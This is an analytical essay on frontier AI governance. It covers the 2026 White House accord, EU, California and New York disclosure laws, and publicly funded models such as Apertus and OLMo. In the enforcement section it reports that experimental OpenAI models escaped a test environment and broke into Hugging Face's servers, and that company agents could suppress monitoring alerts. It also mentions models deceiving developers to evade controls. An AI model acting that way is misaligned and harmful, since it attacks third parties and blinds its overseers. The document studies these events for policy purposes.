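On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Trump published the text the same day. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies promised to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether these work, and have a committee of each company's board evaluate the auditors' reports.

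The accord contains no penalties. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". This seems difficult, because each auditor's report goes to the board of the company it concerns, so OpenAI would not learn that Google had failed an audit unless Google disclosed it. Trump also planned to appoint a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This oversight board could police the companies if it received the auditors' reports and could publish its conclusions.

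The same promise would also have different effects at different companies. At Anthropic, the trust can elect most of the directors who would choose the committee. At OpenAI, the foundation appoints all the directors and already has a safety committee that can halt a release. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he could replace the members of a committee that displeased him. Nvidia sells chips and mostly gives its models away, so controls designed for a company like Anthropic may have little to do with its main business.

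Audits may still do some good. An engineer worried about a model can point to a failed control, and directors who have received a written warning will find it harder to plead ignorance in court if the model later causes harm. That risk of liability gives them a financial reason to act, even without a penalty in the accord. But it also gives a company a reason to choose a lenient auditor or a narrow question, and the accord leaves both choices largely to the company. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. A law could require every developer above a certain size to hire a qualified auditor and send the report to a regulator, including companies that took no part in the White House accord.

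## Disclosure laws and publicly funded models

A law Illinois enacted in mid-2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). Most other laws on frontier models require only disclosure. Developers publish some facts and report others to officials, who may not check them. Some governments have also funded models that anyone can inspect. Researchers can sometimes examine even the training data of these models, but what they learn may not be true of widely used commercial models such as ChatGPT. Disclosure laws do cover those commercial models, although outsiders learn only what the companies disclose.

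### Who must disclose, and to whom

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models on the European market since August 2, 2025, wherever the developer is based. Models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can produce language, images or video. Heavier duties begin at 10^25 operations, where the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". A code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, so Meta must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

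California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it puts most of the duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million (GovBuddy, *SB 53*). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). She had objected that the original lacked "adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended text copies California's definitions almost word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

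| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California |
| What the public sees | A summary of the training data | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new frontier model | Same as California, but the framework must go into detail |
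| What only officials see | Technical documents, incident reports and, under the code, full safety reports | Incident reports and summaries of risks from in-house use | Same as California, plus a filing on who owns the company |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
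| Open models | Partly exempt below the systemic-risk level | No exemption | No exemption, but New York universities are exempt when doing research |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The European exemption for open models is narrow. Developers of these models need not write technical documents for officials or for companies that build on the model, but they must still summarise the training data and have a copyright policy. To qualify, a model's licence must also have no commercial restrictions, so the clause in Kimi K3's licence about large hosting companies would probably disqualify it. Under the two American laws, publishing weights counts as deploying a model, and an open-weight release needs the same public report as a paid service. The White House framework,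 by contrast, exempts open models.

All these thresholds depend on training computation, which is easy to define but only loosely related to danger. A developer that finds a more efficient method could build a frontier model with fewer than 10^26 operations without having to report on it to California. Distillation might have the same effect, since the law counts the operations used to train and modify a model but does not mention those used to train the stronger model it learned from. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

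The American penalties are small. At its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A European fine of 3 percent of a year's revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion. Under both state laws, a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million has to publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents, but the penalty clauses name only large developers.

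### What the duties leave out

Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing used in training, how people use the models, and what effect this has on the economy. They did not expect market forces to change this for many of the most opaque subjects. The laws cover some of these better than others:

| What outsiders lack | What the EU requires | What California and New York require | What stays hidden from the public |
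|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public summary | Nothing in these two acts | The data itself |
| Training computation | Figures for officials on request | Nothing | The figures |
| Results of risk tests | Full reports to officials under the code | Public summaries | Most of the underlying evidence |
| Risks of in-house models | Little, if the model never reaches the market | Confidential summaries | Everything |
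| Incidents | Reports to officials | Reports to officials, then anonymous yearly totals | Which company and model were involved |
| How people use models, and with what effects | Very little | Nothing | Almost everything |

The pattern has a political explanation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. Large developers already published safety frameworks, so a requirement to publish one met little resistance. Requiring them to disclose how many teenagers ask a chatbot about self-harm, and how it answers, would have created a new obligation.

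In the European summary of training data, a developer has to name its largest public datasets and the websites that supplied most of the text it collected, but it can give the amount of text as one of three ranges. The middle range runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, so two developers could report the same range even if one used 10,000 times as much text as the other. A California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. Neither the European summary nor the California documentation would let a researcher check whether a particular test question was in the data.

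The most useful addition may be the reports on in-house models, because neither competitors nor the public can test those models. California requires developers to submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In New York, the state has to agree to the schedule. Both states keep the summaries confidential.

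SB 53 also makes a large developer's published safety framework legally binding. But the developer writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so Anthropic could still have dropped its promise of a unilateral pause. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law secures "disclosure of intent" rather than verified compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) similarly objects that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

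SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who report to the attorney general a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

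The EU has a stronger way to check a company's claims about a closed model. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API or its source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. However, the experts would work for the Commission, and other researchers would get no access.

### The first year of enforcement

SB 53's first major test came in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI itself announced the incident. California said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

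A model can hack another company without its developer having to tell the state, because the hack may not meet the definition of a "critical safety incident." A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A cyberattack counts if it causes catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The only other incidents that count are those in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

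This is a serious flaw in a law meant to give early warning. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because they are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes. California could require developers to report any unauthorised access to an outside system, even if nobody was hurt. New York's law has the same threshold, but it lets the new state office that runs it ask for more information by regulation, so the office could close part of the gap without new legislation.

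California's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI in September while also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive promises about safety. Neither accusation depends on SB 53's definition of an incident. He wants a court to change OpenAI's practices and take any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes his claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of "80 known incidents".

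OpenAI replied that every major laboratory had found the same problem and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports about it. The complaint draws on information OpenAI had disclosed, including its October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. The attorney general can hardly ignore such a report, but if the companies that reveal the most are the easiest to sue, others will be tempted to reveal less. A duty to disclose that applies to every large developer reduces this problem, because withholding information then carries a legal risk too.

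There is still little evidence about how well companies comply. California's first annual summary of incidents is due by January 2027 and will not name the developers. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. In 2025, before the Commission could enforce anything, Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the European code scored slightly higher on transparency, mostly because they published more about their usage policies. However, companies that already valued transparency may have been more willing to sign.

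In *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. They also want California to get fuller information on serious incidents and build up its capacity for evaluation. Several of them have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state agency that receives the incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) agrees that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to let companies choose their safety methods, but it does not justify letting them be the only ones to check what they disclose.

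The state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Whether disclosure helps competitors or attackers

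Developers object that compulsory disclosure would give away what they have paid to learn. At the end of 2025, xAI sued to block California's law on training data, arguing that it would destroy trade secrets. The objection is somewhat persuasive for data, since competitors could use a list of unusual sources to decide where to look. It is much weaker for the results of risk tests, because a competitor that learns how often a model helped with a dangerous request learns almost nothing about how to train one.

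However, the same test report could help attackers if it describes a jailbreak that still works. The laws therefore require developers to publish summaries and send the more sensitive reports to officials. In both states, developers may also redact public documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

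Describing redactions is better than silence, because readers can at least see that something is missing. But the developer decides what to remove, and neither law requires it to send officials the full version. An official who doubts a redaction has to ask for the original, and a vague description may not give anyone a reason to. Requiring developers to file the complete document confidentially would fix this with little extra burden. It would also make state offices more attractive to spies, a risk that already leads California to limit access to reports on in-house models to staff who need to know.

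Confidential reporting answers most of the objection about competitors and attackers, but officials then have to do work that independent researchers would otherwise share.

### Apertus

Publicly funded models avoid this conflict because their developers don't profit from secrecy. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released one called Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. Mozilla praises the consortium for publishing the model's "weights, data, training code". The larger of its two versions has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages, with about 40 percent of the text not in English.

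A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six for each weight and token:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

The model's training compute is below the European threshold for systemic risk and a sixteenth of California's threshold. Training took about six million chip-hours on Alps, a public supercomputer. At a hypothetical $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $12 million, not counting salaries or earlier experiments.

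Apertus performed roughly as well as the models Meta released in 2024, so it was about a year behind the better open-weight models when it appeared. It has one-fortieth as many weights as Kimi K3, and few people would choose it over a leading model for a hard programming task. The Swiss telephone company Swisscom offers Apertus to businesses, and the non-profit service Public AI lets people elsewhere use it.

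Its value for research comes from how the team chose its training text. They left out text from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect it, and applied those requests to older copies of the sites as well. In 2025, researchers at the same universities tested whether such restraint makes models worse, as companies often suggest, by training small models with and without the excluded sites. The models trained without them lost almost no general knowledge, but did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine when major publishers were missing. The models had only 1.5 billion weights, so a frontier model might lose more. The experiment still gave lawmakers evidence about copyright that companies had little reason to produce.

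### OLMo

Ai2, which makes the OLMo models, relied for most of its existence on money from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million over five years to open models for science under Ai2's leadership, with Nvidia providing slightly more than half. The funding is therefore not purely public, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models, but the company has little reason to want the training data kept secret.

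Ai2 estimates that training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $2.75 million, again excluding salaries and failed attempts. The model is much weaker than the leading models, but other researchers can build on its published training record, as the SwaFlow group did with Ai2's corpus. Counting only the people who chat with an OLMo model would miss this kind of use.

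Both projects can pay for models of this size for years, but neither could keep up with frontier models. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $183 million a day, more than Ai2's project will receive in five years. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*.

The gap has only recently become this large. In July 2022, more than 1,000 researchers released BLOOM, a model trained on a French public supercomputer. Chatham House describes it as comparable to GPT-3, which was then two years old. The same essay, from about 2024, called public research institutions and supercomputing centres some of the few bodies able to compete with the commercial giants, which is much harder to believe now.

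### Shared research computing

Governments can also pay for computing time and let researchers decide how to use it. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Through the pilot, academics can apply for time on government and company computers and get access to data and models. A federal task force had proposed $2.6 billion over six years for the full version, or about $430 million a year for all fields of research. A 2023 bill, the CREATE AI Act, was meant to make such a resource permanent.

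The pilot depends partly on computing that companies donate. The donations lower its cost, but companies can stop donating, and researchers may hesitate to publish work that embarrasses a donor.

A smaller part of SB 53 covers CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster with staff to help people use it. The law sets up a 14-member consortium to design the cluster, but this part takes effect only if the state funds it. New York already has Empire AI, a computing centre that the state's universities share, and the RAISE Act exempts it from the disclosure rules.

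Helping people run models may matter as much as building new ones. In Mozilla's survey of developers, the most common difficulty with open models was the cost of computing and infrastructure, named by 27 percent. Only 17 percent complained that the models were not good enough. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a Northeastern University project with a $9 million federal grant, runs large open-weight models so that researchers elsewhere can examine and alter the models' internal activity without paying for the computing and infrastructure themselves.

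Suppose a government had $100 million to spend on independent research. At the prices above, it could choose among these:

| Choice | What it buys |
|---|---|
| Contribute to one $1 billion frontier model | A tenth of the model |
| Repeat Olmo 3's training with one change each time | About 36 complete runs |
| Rent chips at $2 an hour | About 5,700 chips for a year |

If one copy of Kimi K3 needed 40 chips, the last choice could run about 140 copies all year. The second would suit researchers who want to know how training produces a behaviour, and the third those who need a strong model to study. The first would buy nothing useful unless someone else paid the other $900 million.

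### Whether public models need to match the frontier

How capable a model researchers need depends on what they want to know. To find out how a model comes to flatter its users, they can repeat its training with changes. A weak model is enough if it shows this behaviour, and one that is cheap to train is better because they can train it many times. OLMo and Apertus are well suited to this work.

Some dangers appear only in capable models. Researchers can't test whether a monitor would catch a long cyberattack by using a model that can't carry one out. They also can't assume that a safeguard that works on a model with 32 billion weights will work on a model that recognises when people are testing it. They can often do this research with companies' open-weight models, which are only months behind the frontier.

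Other questions concern one company's model or conduct. Research on a public model such as Apertus, or even one better than Claude, cannot show whether OpenAI's monitoring works or what Claude does when Anthropic's staff use it. Finding out requires disclosure, an inspector with legal powers, or access that the company grants. Public projects can help indirectly by training people who know what to ask. An official who has run a large training job is more likely to notice that a safety report omits a standard test.

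Most safety research and oversight does not need a public frontier model. The strongest exception would arise if companies stopped releasing strong open weights or kept their best models in-house for much longer, because independent researchers might then have nothing close to the frontier to study. Meta and Chinese developers have already shown that a company's openness depends on its market position, so a government should not assume that companies will keep releasing weights for free.

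A public laboratory could plan to follow the leading models with a steady lag instead of trying to match them. BLOOM and Apertus ended up with such a lag. Suppose that better methods cut the cost of reaching any given ability by two thirds each year. A model that cost $1 billion at the frontier would then cost about $110 million to match two years later. The laboratory could keep the rest of its budget for experiments, whereas matching the frontier would require billions of dollars for every generation of models.

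### A research commons or an international laboratory

Konwinski proposes a research commons with frontier-scale computing, larger than the present projects. Governments, philanthropists and companies would fund it, and leading scientists could work there without joining a closed laboratory. He admits that it would not match the biggest companies' budgets, but thinks scarcity could push researchers towards designs and safety methods that companies overlook.

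That hope is reasonable for unprofitable methods, but less so for cheap ways to improve capabilities, because companies would adopt those too and run them on more chips. An incident from mid-2026 gives him a better argument. Anthropic had introduced a policy that allowed its product to silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems, but reversed it after researchers objected. Scientists can't trust results from an instrument that might secretly change its behaviour, whatever the reason.

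Other proposals would pool money between countries, often under the name "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, estimated that such a laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years. CERN spends a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. Its members also share an interest in particle physics, which has little commercial or military value, whereas countries in an AI laboratory would each want to use its results first.

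A more limited version would give an international group of safety researchers plenty of computing power and access to companies' models. It would cost less, but the international laboratory would still have to negotiate access with the companies, as evaluators do now, unless its member countries passed laws requiring it. It might also draw good safety researchers away from the laboratories that have the most dangerous models.

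### Public money and the race

A public laboratory at the frontier could make the race worse. In Gan's model, adding a fourth equal competitor raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 81 percent. The model assumes companies racing for a prize, so the figure would not apply directly to a laboratory that did not want to win one. But governments have their own reasons to hurry, such as national prestige and military advantage, and a minister who has spent €30 billion will want results. Konwinski also describes his commons in competitive terms, as "a heavyweight contender".

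A public laboratory's openness could add to the problem. In Gan's model, publication slows companies because all of them publish everything at once. If only the public laboratory published, companies would take its methods, add their own secrets and keep racing, partly at taxpayers' expense.

Supporters of a public laboratory can reasonably reply that it could attract scientists who would otherwise speed up development at a company, and that it would keep knowledge of frontier AI from belonging only to a handful of firms. Some proposals go further and would replace the competing developers with one international laboratory and ban frontier development elsewhere. This could end the race if countries enforced the ban, but it would concentrate power even more than the present market does.

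Projects like Apertus and OLMo carry little of this risk because they are too far behind to threaten anyone's lead. They also serve people whom companies neglect. A New Zealand broadcaster, for example, built speech models for te reo Māori, a language that Mozilla says has almost no commercial market. A funder wanting to stay out of the race could pay for repeatable experiments, computing time and safety research. It could judge a laboratory by what other researchers did with its work rather than by its place in the rankings, which would soon give the staff the same reason to hurry as everyone else.
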